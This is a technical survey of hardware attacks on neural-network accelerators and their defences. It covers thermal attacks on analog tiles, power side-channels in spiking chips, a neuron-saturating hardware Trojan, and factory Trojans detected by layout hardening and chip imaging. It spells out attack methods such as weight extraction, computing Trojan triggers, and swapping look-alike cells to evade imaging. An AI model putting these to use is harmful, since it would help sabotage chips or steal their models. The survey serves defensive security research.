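In the worst case, the attacker held 80% of the tiles and controlled both their inputs and their weights. ResNet18's image classification accuracy fell from 93.14% to 54.57%, and DenseNet40's fell from 86.92% to 17.76%. VGG8 lost only about four points, because it ran on a smaller system in which the attacker had fewer tiles and could produce less heat. The damage generally became serious once the attacker held at least half the tiles. Setting only the network's first inputs to their maximum caused no measurable heating.

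The countermeasure moves the most important weights out of the analog array. Bommana and colleagues estimate how much an error in each weight would harm the network and select the top 10% in each layer. The chip sets the cells for these weights to the lowest conductance, and a digital error-correction unit adds the missing products to the converter's output. For example, if a weight should be 145, the cell holds 0 and the unit adds 145 whenever the cell's input bit is 1. In the measured array, heating changed the low conductance by 5 nanosiemens and the high one by 40, so a protected cell should contribute about an eighth as much error as a cell at high conductance.

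The correction unit adds 12.2% to the area and 10.2% to the power, but it adds no delay because it works while the array computes. The protection raised energy use by about 6%. In most cases it restored accuracy to within 1 or 2% of normal, but it failed for DenseNet40 when the attacker held 80% of the tiles and the temperature rose by more than 40 kelvins.

Bommana and colleagues consider the correction reliable for temperature rises up to about 25 kelvins and recommend temperature sensors to detect larger ones. They also advise providers to limit a shared system to 100–150 tiles and not to surround one tenant's tiles with another's. These placement rules need no extra circuits but may leave some hardware unused.

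### What a burst of spikes reveals

Weight theft is a realistic aim against spiking hardware too. An attacker who only measures the supply does not disturb the neurons, so the defences against glitches or heat would not detect the attack. In simulations of axon hillock neurons, *SCANN* found that different weights, thresholds, capacitors and layer sizes produce distinct patterns of power and spike timing. The attacker identifies these properties by comparing the patterns with those from simulations or test chips. Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025), in *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks*, describe how to use CPA to recover an implemented network's weights and thresholds by comparing different parts of a trace.

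The defences with the most detailed figures come from *FlexSpy* (Sapui, Pal and Tahoori, 2026) and a chapter of Sapui's dissertation. Both simulate spiking networks made from thin-film transistors on flexible material, for uses such as health monitors worn on the skin. These circuits have little shielding, and their parts share supply lines. The simulated attacks target the input's class and each layer's firing rate, but not individual weights.

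When spikes arrive, the active synapses conduct together and raise the supply current for as long as the burst lasts. The increase is approximately

ΔI = V · Σ_i g_i · s_i,

where V is the voltage at the neuron's input node, g_i the conductance of synapse i and s_i its activity. Suppose V is 0.5 volts and two synapses have conductances of 2 and 6 microsiemens. The current rises by 1 microampere when only the first is active and by 4 when both are. Different inputs activate different synapses, so they produce different steps in the current.

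The attacker places a small resistor in the supply line and records one current trace. Sharp changes in the current mark the start and end of each burst, so the attacker needs no timing signal from inside the chip. The attacker then gives a classifier the average increase in current during each burst and the number and spacing of spikes.

The classifier reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of a class above a random example from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.85 at a low supply voltage and 0.82 at a high temperature. The estimated firing rates had a normalised squared error of 0.14. If Sapui normalised by the variance, as is usual, the estimates captured about 86% of the variation between rates. The attacker could also tell how many synapses were active, from zero to four, with 87.3%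 accuracy.

About 88% of the information about the class came from the spikes, and the rest from quirks of the individual device. An attacker could therefore probably train on one device and attack another. A comparable flexible network without spikes, whose currents change smoothly, leaked less. On one dataset, the attack reached an AUC of 0.82 against this network, compared with 0.90 against the spiking version.

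### Jitter and dummy conductances

Spike-time jitter randomly shifts each neuron's firing time by up to 5%. A small random current changes the effective threshold, so bursts no longer line up from one trace to the next. The jitter makes averaging traces less effective, but it barely changes the step heights, and the attacker can still find the edges of each burst.

Dummy conductances reduce the steps themselves. A transistor that acts as a resistor switches on together with the synapse and supplies a counter-current, which partly cancels the increase. Balanced comparators in a converter work similarly. The direction of the counter-current matters because a dummy load usually draws current while the real load is off, and one that drew from the same supply at the same moment would make the step larger. *FlexSpy* allows the branch to connect to ground or to a complementary supply line. If a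 second line provides the counter-current, an attacker who measures both lines could add the two measurements. The simulations cover only a single-trace attack, so they don't test this possibility.

Sapui measures the effect with a spike-leakage index, which is the fraction of the uncertainty about a secret that disappears when someone sees the current of one circuit block during one burst. The index ranges from 0, when the current reveals nothing about the secret, to 1, when it reveals the secret completely. The table gives the values for the burst that leaks most, on a dataset labelled P-Cons.

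| Circuit block | No defence | Jitter | Dummy conductances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Charging stage | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Reset stage | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

For the synapses, jitter lowers the index by 22%, dummy conductances by 60%, and both together by 69%. The 69% figure is one source of the reported 70% reduction, and it refers to information rather than current or correlation. The dissertation also reports a drop in "total leakage" for six datasets without saying how it combines its measures. That drop was 70% on one dataset and between 50% and 60% on the others, including 56% on P-Cons. The abstract of *FlexSpy* gives a range of 38–70%, but 38% matches the best result for the network without spikes, so 50% is a safer planning figure for a spiking chip.

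For weak leaks with normally distributed noise, the information in a trace is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation ρ:

information ≈ 0.72 · ρ² bits.

Since the number of traces an attack needs grows as 1/ρ², cutting the information by 69% multiplies that number by about 3.2. If the 70% had referred to the correlation, the factor would have been 11. The 3.2 is only a rough guide because a leak that starts at 0.55 is not weak. A simple limit also shows an increase, as identifying the secret with certainty takes at least two observations without the defences (1/0.55, rounded up) and at least six with them (1/0.17, rounded up).

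Sapui does not report how many traces these attacks need. If the defences had the same effect on the flexible analog classifiers that Pal and colleagues attacked, the number of traces needed would rise from 8,000–9,000 to at most about 29,000. At 1 millisecond per trace, that would add at most about 20 seconds of recording. Neither defence would do much to protect fixed weights from someone who can query the chip for hours.

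The defences may be more useful for private inputs that occur only once, such as a heartbeat. Their usefulness then depends on how well the attacker can classify a single protected trace, but the dissertation gives neither the AUC nor the error in the firing rates with the defences switched on.

Together, the two defences add 3.5–5% to the area and 7–9% to the power, and reduce accuracy by 0.2–0.5 percentage points. The dataset with the smallest reduction in leakage, 50%, also had the highest overheads. Sapui does not report the overheads of jitter and dummy conductances separately. Once the dummy conductances are in place, jitter lowers the synapses' index only from 0.22 to 0.17, so a designer should find out how much of the added power comes from jitter before including it.

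### Combining the two kinds of protection

A dummy neuron must fire at a steady rate whatever the network is processing, so that a glitch can be distinguished from a change in the data. Its current is therefore nearly constant, and an attacker can subtract it. A dummy conductance must instead follow the data in order to hide it. When the supply drops, its current changes along with that of the synapses, but no circuit compares either current with a fixed value, so the change goes undetected.

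A stable threshold does not hide spikes and may make them easier to read. In Sapui's simulations, the attack worked less well at a low supply voltage than at the normal one. Neurons that behave the same at every voltage would produce more uniform traces, so an attacker's training data would fit more devices and conditions. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to repeat the leakage tests after hardening the neurons.

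Jitter and glitch detection can be used together. If the dummy neuron's spikes also shifted independently by up to 5%, the average error over 100 spikes would be about 0.3%, far below the 10% change that signals a glitch. Jitter in the working neurons seems tolerable, since it contributed to an accuracy loss of at most half a point. However, those results come from different networks. The 3.49% loss with the wider transistor also shows that a shift of about 5% can do more harm when it affects every neuron in the same direction during training.

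The overheads cannot simply be added together. The 3% for the new driver is a share of the driver's power, the 11% and 25% appear to be shares of a neuron's, and the 1% for detection is a share of the whole network's. The 7–9% for jitter and dummy conductances comes from flexible circuits that run at a few kilohertz, not from 65-nanometre silicon. A designer who wants both kinds of protection has to simulate them in one circuit to find the combined overhead.

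One alternative is to separate the neurons from the outside supply. The current equalizer that protected a sensor's converter does this with capacitors that take turns powering the circuit, and it should also hide bursts of spikes. It might soften glitches too, because each capacitor is disconnected from the supply while it powers the neurons. A dip could still leave the next capacitor short of charge, so the neurons would also need a stable threshold. The equalizer raised the converter's power consumption by 91%, far more than any of the neuron defences adds.

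## A Trojan inside one spiking neuron

A stable threshold protects a neuron from a disturbed power supply, but not from a circuit hidden in the chip to make it fire. Raptis, Kling and colleagues designed such a Trojan in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). It stays inactive until one particular neuron produces a rare pattern of spikes. From then on, that neuron fires at every time step whatever the input, and the extra spikes corrupt the network's decisions. Unlike the Trojan that isolates single weights to help a thief copy the network, this one lets an attacker choose when to make the network useless.

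Fault researchers had already developed circuits that detect a permanently firing neuron and switch it off. These circuits should work against some versions of the Trojan, but the studies that propose them tested them only against faults.

### One neuron that never stops firing

The attack builds on research into defective chips. In 2021, Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues simulated faulty neurons in two networks (*Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*). A dead neuron, which never fires, reduced accuracy only if it was in one of the last two layers. A saturated neuron, which never stops firing, could reduce accuracy whichever layer it was in.

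Raptis and colleagues repeated the experiment with three networks, which recognise handwritten digits, hand gestures and spoken digits. They saturated one neuron at a time and measured the accuracy. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful neuron in each layer. The last figure in each column is for the output layer.

| Layer | Handwritten digits (98.19% accurate) | Gestures (86.36%) | Spoken digits (76.59%) |
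|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 | 69.32 | 71.42 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 2.65 | 66.43 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 77.27 | 70.23 |
| 4 | 89.29 | 77.27 | 72.08 |
| 5 | 89.29 | – | – |

At worst, the Trojan leaves each network no better than guessing. The gesture network, for example, has eleven classes, and its accuracy drops to 9.09%, or one in eleven. The output layer is an obvious target, but it has so few neurons that a defender could inspect them all. Raptis and colleagues therefore recommend placing the Trojan in a hidden layer, where the damage can be just as great.

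They also built a digital version on an FPGA, with a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards. When its input activated the Trojan, accuracy fell from 85% to 25% because the network classified every card as hearts. The dormant Trojan added 62 logic cells to the original 44,704 (0.138%) and raised power from 3.516 to 3.517 watts (0.028%). The power increase is one step in the last reported digit, so the real difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 milliwatts.

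A transistor-level simulation of a single analog neuron confirmed that it fires continuously after the Trojan is activated. The paper gives no area or power figures for the analog version, so the FPGA results are only a rough guide for an analog accelerator.

### Before and after activation

A dormant Trojan only compares one neuron's output with a stored pattern. It changes no weights or spikes, so the network has normal accuracy and passes ordinary tests.

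The pattern must not occur by accident, because that would expose the Trojan. Raptis and colleagues checked that their pattern never appeared in 1,341 gesture recordings of 1.45 seconds each. That is about 32 minutes of input, which is weak evidence about a camera that runs for months. A customer could play a week of recorded input to a new chip, about 300 times as much, and then look for a neuron that keeps firing. This test would take little effort, but it would miss a well-chosen pattern.

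The Trojan is easy to notice once it activates. Spiking neurons are mostly silent, and a healthy network should stop firing soon after its input stops. In the gesture simulation, however, a saturated neuron fires every millisecond, or about 1,450 times per recording. In one example, the correct output neuron stopped firing and a wrong one gained more than 100 spikes.

A device could detect this without any new circuits by occasionally replaying a few stored inputs that it previously classified correctly. With one card of each suit, the infected FPGA would get only hearts right. Raptis and colleagues do not propose this check, but it follows from their results. If the device ran the check once a minute, an attacker could cause about a minute of wrong decisions. The device would then have to stop or switch to a backup, so the attacker could still put it out of service.

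### When the provider also trains the network

Raptis and colleagues assume a customer who owns the training data but lacks the computers to train a network on it. The accelerator's supplier trains the network in its cloud and also provides the compiler, the software that assigns each neuron in the network to a neuron circuit on the chip.

This gives the company everything the attack needs. During design, the company hides the Trojan in an arbitrary neuron circuit. After training, it looks for a neuron that does great damage when saturated and uses the trained weights to calculate an input that produces the rare pattern at that neuron. The compiler then places the neuron on the infected circuit. Nobody has tested the attack with a less powerful provider, so the effects of removing some of this control are inferences.

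If the customer trains the network privately, the provider cannot find the most harmful neuron or calculate the input that activates the Trojan. It also cannot check the pattern against the customer's data, although a pattern with many spikes would probably still be rare. Private training also removes another risk, since a provider that trains the network could plant a backdoor in the weights without needing a hardware Trojan.

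But the compiler has to read the trained weights. If it runs on the provider's servers, training privately does little to keep the weights secret, so the customer needs a compiler that works offline. An attacker could also buy the finished product and extract the weights by measuring its power consumption. Defences against weight theft therefore make this Trojan harder to activate. They would not help against a Trojan with a different trigger, such as a timer.

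The customer can instead limit the damage by assigning neurons to circuits at random. In the handwriting network, saturating a neuron greatly reduced accuracy only in the last two layers, which have 84 and 10 neurons. The infected circuit would receive one of those 94 neurons about 5% of the time. Otherwise, activating the Trojan would reduce accuracy by less than four percentage points. Raptis and colleagues report that 1,598 of the network's 1,790 neurons were harmful when saturated, but they count a neuron as harmful if it causes even one additional error in the whole dataset.

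The other networks would benefit less. About two-thirds of the gesture network's neurons are in layers where a Trojan in the worst neuron causes a drop of at least 69 points, though one in a typical neuron there may do much less harm. In the spoken-digit network, every layer contains a neuron where a Trojan causes a drop of at least 66 points.

An attacker who has the trained weights can still activate the Trojan despite random placement. Raptis and colleagues needed about two minutes to calculate a 15-millisecond input for the gesture network. At that rate, an attacker could prepare an input for each of the 1,790 neurons in the handwriting network in 60 hours and feed them all to the chip in 27 seconds. A customer should therefore keep the weights private as well as choose the mapping.

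The hardware may limit that choice. Many accelerators process a whole group of neurons in one core, so the customer can move only the group. In a crossbar, each neuron sits at the end of a column, so the column permutations that scramble stored weights would also change which neuron uses which circuit. But they would move neurons only within a layer, so they could not keep the handwriting network's fourth layer away from an infected circuit.

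### Looking for a dormant Trojan

Imaging the chip might reveal a neuron circuit that differs from its neighbours, but the process destroys the sample. Raptis and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide the difference by copying the extra circuit into every core and enabling only one. The copies would multiply the Trojan's area, which might make it easier to find in other ways.

A tester could also try to activate the Trojan. Raptis and colleagues estimate the number of inputs for an exhaustive search as

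d × N × 2^d,

where d is the length of the pattern in time steps and N is the number of neurons. For the handwriting network and a pattern of length 10, this gives 10 × 1,790 × 1,024, or about 18.3 million inputs. (The paper's text says "d < 10", but the total matches a length of exactly 10.) At two minutes each, calculating them all would take one graphics processor about 70 years. Raptis and colleagues conclude that exhaustive coverage is impossible.

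For patterns this short, that is too pessimistic. The extra factor of d seems to allow for patterns of unknown length, but inputs that produce every ten-step pattern also produce all the shorter ones. Many of the 1,024 patterns cannot occur, because a neuron has to rest after each spike. If it rests for at least one time step, only 144 patterns remain, and the total falls to 1,790 × 144 = 257,760 inputs. One graphics processor could calculate these in about a year, and 100 could do so in less than four days.

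Playing the inputs to the chip would take only about an hour. The tester would not need to check for a saturated neuron after each input, because the Trojan stays active once triggered. The customer could also restrict the search to the 94 neurons that can cause large losses, which would reduce it to 13,536 inputs and 19 days on one processor.

These estimates assume that the search finds an input for every possible pattern, which nobody has shown. They also grow quickly with pattern length. At 20 steps, a neuron that rests for one step can produce 17,711 patterns, and a full search would again need more than 30 million inputs. An exhaustive test can therefore rule out short patterns but not this type of Trojan in general.

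Ordinary fault tests are much shorter. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks*, report near-perfect fault coverage from a test that lasts only as long as a few dataset samples. But that test is meant to find neurons that already misbehave, so it would miss a dormant Trojan. It would be more useful in the field, where a chip could repeat it during idle periods to find an activated Trojan.

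Power fingerprinting compares a chip's power consumption with that of chips known to be clean, but the customer in this scenario has none. If the provider puts the Trojan into the design, every chip it sells has the same extra circuit, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the Trojan. The 0.028% increase in power would also be hard to distinguish from normal variation between chips. If clean chips differed by 1%, that would be about 35 milliwatts, compared with 1 milliwatt for the Trojan.

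Measuring a small part of the chip looks more promising. The circuit that checks for the pattern runs all the time, while the neurons around it are mostly idle. If a probe covered an area that normally draws 10 milliwatts, an extra milliwatt would stand out. Raptis and colleagues list electromagnetic, thermal and optical measurements that could pick up this difference, and note that a clean reference helps but is not strictly necessary. They did not try any of these measurements on their FPGA.

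### Blocking the input

A filter could block the triggering input before it activates the Trojan, since that input looks unlike normal data. Raptis and colleagues consider such filters and better test generation the two most promising defences, but nobody has yet adapted the filters to spiking accelerators.

False alarms are the main difficulty. A camera that checks its input in 15-millisecond windows processes 5.76 million windows a day, so one false alarm per million would interrupt it about six times a day. A filter between the sensor and the accelerator could at least come from a different supplier, so the accelerator's provider could not tamper with the filter.

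### Detecting and silencing the neuron

Spyrou and colleagues propose two detectors for saturated neurons. One runs when the chip is idle, sending a short pulse to all the neurons at once and flagging any that keep firing after it ends. The other runs during normal operation and counts how many times a neuron fires between two incoming spikes. A healthy neuron usually needs several incoming spikes to fire once, so eight output spikes without any input indicate saturation.

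Later designs handle faults in digital chips. *SoftSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2022) silences a neuron whose internal voltage value stays at or above the threshold for two clock cycles. It also replaces weights that have become implausibly large. A follow-up, *RescueSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2023), uses a map of known faults to keep the network from using saturated neurons and to store the important bits of each weight in working cells. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights in a faulty core and moves that core's calculations to a healthy one.

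| Defence | Reported overhead | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Idle-time detector (Spyrou and colleagues) | A switch, a logic gate and a latch per neuron | Simulated neuron faults |
| Run-time counter (Spyrou and colleagues) | A 3-bit counter and a latch per neuron | Simulated neuron faults |
| *SoftSNN* | 14–18% area, up to 6% delay, up to 60% energy | Random temporary errors |
| *RescueSNN* | 36.5% area, up to about 30% energy | Random permanent faults |
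| Cao and colleagues | About 27% on the busiest core, with half the cores faulty | Simulated faults that the chip has already located |

Much of this overhead is unrelated to saturated neurons. In *SoftSNN*, most of the added area is for checking weights. In *RescueSNN*, nearly all of it is for rearranging the bits of the weights, and a simpler version that only avoids faulty neurons needs no such circuits. A designer worried only about this Trojan could therefore add much less overhead, but none of the papers gives a separate figure for this. Sorrentino and colleagues rank neuron-level fault tolerance among the defences closest to practical use, but note that its full hardware overhead still needs validation.

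No published test has tried any of these five defences against a Trojan, and some would probably miss this one. The digital Trojan adds false spikes after the neuron's calculation, so the voltage value that *SoftSNN* monitors would look normal while the false spikes reached the next layer. The run-time counter could also miss the Trojan, because every incoming spike resets it. At one false spike per millisecond, the counter needs about 8 milliseconds without input to detect the Trojan, and a busy neuron may rarely have such a gap.

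Counting spikes on the shared line that carries them to other neurons would avoid both problems. If the counter reads the same signal as the next layer, hiding spikes from the counter would also hide them from the network. This addresses the objection by Raptis and colleagues that an attacker could falsify a neuron's output before it reaches a counter. An 8-bit counter for each neuron in the handwriting network would take less than 2 kilobytes of memory. The provider could still sabotage the counter, so it is safest on a separate chip, if the accelerator makes its internal spikes available.

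*On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible detector, an on-chip classifier that learns the normal spike counts of single neurons or groups. It learns from a healthy network, so it needs no examples of faults. The paper presents it as a fault detector as well.

Once a chip has found the saturated neuron, it can make that neuron dead, meaning that it no longer spikes. In the analog neuron that Spyrou and colleagues simulated, one extra transistor switches off the output. The chip can instead set all the neuron's outgoing weights to zero, which should also block the digital Trojan's false spikes. Losing the neuron does little harm if the network was trained with dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training so that the network does not rely on any one of them. With dropout, the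 handwriting network lost no accuracy even when 40% of the neurons in its last hidden layer were dead.

That protection depends on whoever trains the network. A malicious provider could leave out dropout, so that silencing the infected neuron would still reduce accuracy. A customer who receives the trained weights can check for this by disabling neurons one at a time in software. Raptis and colleagues needed about a day in total to simulate both dead and saturated faults in every neuron of their handwriting network.

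Spyrou and colleagues use three copies of each output neuron and take a majority vote. Output neurons make up only 0.57% of their handwriting network and 0.04% of their gesture network, so the copies add few neurons. If one copy contained a Trojan, the other two would outvote it. But a Trojan in a hidden layer would send the same false spikes to all three copies, which would all produce the same wrong output.

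The map that *RescueSNN* uses would not show a dormant Trojan, but the chip could add the infected neuron to the map after the Trojan activates. The method of Cao and colleagues is a poorer fit because the faulty core keeps forwarding spikes, so a Trojan between the calculation and the router might keep sending false ones. Shutting down the whole core would be safer when a Trojan is suspected, although a nearly full chip may lack the memory to move that core's neurons elsewhere.

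Testing the analog defence against the analog Trojan should be fairly simple, because Raptis et al. and Spyrou et al. adapted the same published neuron circuit and their papers share an author. A simulation combining the two would show whether the extra transistor silences the infected neuron, and how many false spikes the neuron emits before that.

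## Keeping Trojans out of the layout and the factory

A company that designs its own accelerator can trust its own work, so it mainly has to worry about what outsiders add afterwards. Most of its checks examine a description of the chip, such as source code or a layout, and are useless once someone else can change the next version. Microscope images show the finished chip. In the main test of this method, researchers found 37 of 40 changes, but imaging destroys each chip, and the test covered only digital chips.

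### What each check covers

A digital chip starts as source code. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Another program places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the chips. Analog blocks such as converters usually have no source code, because engineers draw their circuits directly.

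| Who holds the design | What they could change | Checks that miss the change | Checks that could still find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a circuit block | The block's source code or netlist | Reviews of the company's own code | Searching the block for rarely used logic |
| Firm that places and routes | Gates and wires in the layout | Searches of source code and netlists | Comparing the returned layout with the netlist |
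| Anyone who stores or forwards the layout file | Cells and wires in the file | Layout checks before sending | A digital signature on the file |
| Factory | Masks and processing steps | All checks on design files | Electrical tests and imaging |

FANCI, a tool that searches for rarely used logic, works well only for the first row. Suppose a trigger consists of an AND gate with 16 inputs. Changing one input affects the output only if the other 15 are all 1, which is true for one combination in 2¹⁵, or 32,768. FANCI can flag such a gate without activating the Trojan. But it can't find a gate that the factory adds, because that gate never appears in the company's netlist. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about simulation, which cannot cover a circuit that does not exist yet.

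Signatures have a similar limit. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting the integrity of submitted layout files, restricting access and logging changes. These measures should stop someone who intercepts the file, but the factory can still change the masks after verifying the signature.

### A Trojan the size of one gate

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) showed in *A2* how small a Trojan added at the factory can be. They manufactured a 65-nanometre processor with a Trojan that gives an ordinary program full control of the system. A Trojan that waits for a long series of rare events normally needs a digital counter. Their Trojan instead uses a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a normally quiet wire switches and slowly loses it. Only unusually frequent switching charges the capacitor enough to activate the Trojan.

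A2 needs as little as one added gate, while a comparable digital Trojan needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. In the published image of the chip, A2's trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 0.0006% of the 2.1-square-millimetre processor. The paper gives only an upper limit of 0.08%. Yang and colleagues cite an early power-fingerprinting method that detects only Trojans making up at least 0.01% of the circuit, about 16 times the share measured from the image.

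The trigger's switching is just as hard to detect. In simulation, the trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts, while the processor's measured power varied by up to 3 microwatts around averages of 6 to 24 milliwatts. It delayed the signal on the wire that feeds it by about 1 picosecond, or 0.03% of the 4-nanosecond clock cycle (the paper gives 0.33%, apparently by mistake). The Trojan worked in all ten chips tested, from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never activated it.

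An analog accelerator could hide such a trigger even better. The trigger works much like a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so in a spiking chip it would resemble the legitimate circuits around it.

### Filling the empty space

Yang and colleagues put their Trojan in a gap between cells. Their layout was 80% full, and they describe 60–70% as typical. Designers normally close these gaps with filler cells, but an attacker can remove them without affecting the chip's function.

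Built-in self-authentication (BISA) fills the gaps with working logic that forms a test circuit. After manufacture, a tester applies known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If the attacker has removed a cell, the outputs should change.

Yang and colleagues object that this works only if the cells fill every gap, contain no redundant logic and are fully tested. The cells also need wires, which leaves less room for the chip's own wiring and can slow the chip or make it impossible to route. Yang and colleagues give no measurements for these objections, but the added area and power can be roughly estimated. Filling the last 20% of a layout that is 80% full adds a quarter to the cell area. If the new cells leak as much current as the old ones, the logic's idle power also rises by about a quarter. Its switching power would hardly change, because the test circuit is inactive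 during normal use.

Knechtel and colleagues organised a contest to test how well dense layouts keep Trojans out. Four teams hardened the layouts of six encryption circuits in a 7-nanometre design kit. They made the layouts smaller, moved cells to break up gaps and added buffers or extra logic. The fullest layout was 94.6% full. An attacking team then tried to insert 36 Trojans, each adding less than 0.5% to the cell count.

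The attackers made 108 attempts on the three best teams' layouts. Their automatic method initially succeeded only once without breaking any timing or manufacturing rule, and an improved version succeeded 18 times. After trying to repair the remaining violations by hand, they estimated that they could fully insert about 84% of the Trojans. Each automatic attempt took only tens of minutes, so a factory employee might manage it without arousing suspicion.

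The attackers made room by removing unnecessary buffers and shrinking oversized gates, so buffers are a poor way to fill empty space. Logic that the chip needs is harder to remove. One team used logic locking, which adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, and also routed some wires along longer paths to use up routing space. The improved attack succeeded in 4 of 36 attempts on this team's layouts and 9 of 36 on the winner's. The attempts left an average of 35 manufacturing violations in the locked layouts and 8 in the winner's, and the attackers considered more than 30 too many to repair completely. The team came third because the score also counted design quality, but its approach looks promising for a designer who cares most about Trojans. *TroLLoc* (2024) also combines logic locking with layout hardening.

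The defences hardly changed power consumption, and most of the layouts became smaller. The main drawback was the labour required. The 23 defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours, and the three attackers 1,080. The contest banned filler and spare cells, so it did not test BISA, and nobody manufactured the chips.

The crossbar of an analog accelerator has few gaps, but there is more space in the control logic and around the converters, where designers place decoupling capacitors and unused dummy devices. An attacker could shrink one of these capacitors to make room for a Trojan. A logic test would not detect this, and measuring the total capacitance would probably not reveal a loss of 13 square micrometres. Filling should work better against the Trojan that silences converters, because it needs space at every converter.

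### Guarding wires and splitting production

A Trojan also needs a connection to the circuit it attacks. *T-TER* (2019) proposes tamper-evident routing as a defence against A2. The general idea is to surround a critical wire with guard wires, so an attacker has to cut or move a guard to reach it. Electrical tests after manufacture can check whether the guards are intact.

A cut is easy to detect because the test signal no longer arrives. A small detour is harder to detect. If normal manufacturing variation changes a guard's delay by 5%, a tester cannot reliably detect a detour that adds 1%.

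The overhead depends on how many wires need guards. In a processor, the designer can focus on guarding the few wires that control access rights. An accelerator with 128 converters might need a guarded control wire for each converter, and a spiking chip might need one for every neuron. Guards next to the column wires would also add capacitance, so the columns would take longer to settle. Designers would need to simulate this effect before using guards inside the array.

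Split manufacturing hides part of the design from an untrusted factory, which makes only the transistors and the lowest wires. A trusted factory adds the remaining wires. The untrusted factory can see the gates but not all of their connections, so an attacker there has a harder time finding a worthwhile target for a Trojan.

Researchers have weakened this defence by exploiting the regular way design software places gates. Yang and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed up to 96% of the missing wires. They also point out that A2 changes a stored bit directly, and the circuit that stores the bit remains in the untrusted part. Splitting the chip above its lowest metal layer could stop A2, but the two factories would have to align an enormous number of tiny connections. Yang and colleagues knew of no manufactured chip that had shown this to be workable. They call split manufacturing in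 general prohibitively expensive but give no figure.

The method would probably hide even less of an analog accelerator. A crossbar's rows, columns and converters form such a regular pattern that a factory could recognise them with hardly any need for the missing wires. Resistive cells often sit among the metal layers above the transistors, so a trusted factory could add the cells. That would protect the cells but not the converters and neurons underneath.

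### Comparing chips with their layouts

None of these defences shows what the factory made. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested whether microscope images can do so. They used four digital chips from different process generations, with 3.4 million cells in total.

The researchers could not add Trojans to chips that already existed, so one team secretly changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. The comparison still had to find the ten places where each chip differed from its layout. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, which imitates an added cell. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells.

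The second team did not know where the changes were. It milled and etched the silicon away from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software joined thousands of images and aligned them with the layout. To find added cells, it searched the filler areas for vias, small metal contacts that appear as bright dots. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another of the same type.

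| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Analysis time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

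The 517 false alarms are manageable, since a person spending one minute on each could check them all in less than nine hours. Some came from dirt, and at 28 nanometres a single speck can hide a whole row of cells. A clean room would help, and a better microscope might too, although Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED that this would be a multi-million-dollar investment.

The perfect scores in the three older generations come from finding all 18 replaced cells, a sample small enough that the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. At 28 nanometres, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

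The results for added cells are still encouraging for detecting A2, which Yang and colleagues had expected visual inspection to miss because one malicious gate looks almost the same as all the others. A2 occupies a place where the layout shows filler, and Puschner and colleagues found all 16 changes of this kind. Their method should therefore have a good chance of finding A2, although they did not test it on that chip.

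### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out why the method had missed three cells. Their software aligns 50 examples of each cell type and keeps only the contacts that appear in most of them, which removes dust and noise. It then checks whether a suspicious cell matches another type better than the type specified in the layout.

This method found all 24 replaced cells. At 28 nanometres it produced 91 false alarms, compared with 343 for the earlier method. At 65 nanometres it produced more than 5,000, compared with six, because the software counted bright flaws in the images as contacts. Dorschel and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods. They developed their method on these images, so a blind test on new chips would be stronger evidence.

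They also found that some pairs of cells do different things but have the same pattern of contacts, a problem that better images alone may not solve. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. The 28-nanometre library contained five pairs with identical patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries one each, and the 65-nanometre library none, although some of its pairs were very similar.

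Puschner and colleagues made their changes at random positions, but a real attacker can choose which cells to replace. If imaging had a 50% chance of finding each replaced cell, independently of the others, it would miss every cell of a ten-cell Trojan only about once in 1,000 cases. An attacker who uses only identical pairs could escape detection every time. Dorschel and colleagues showed in layouts, which they did not manufacture, that swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, disables a processor's access checks. The swaps need no new wires, so filled gaps and guard wires would not prevent them either. Their effect is permanent, so ordinary tests might reveal the fault. A version with a trigger would need many more changes.

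As a remedy, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. This added only 0.013% to the area, 0.022% to the power and 0.047% to the delay of the 28-nanometre processor. The factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

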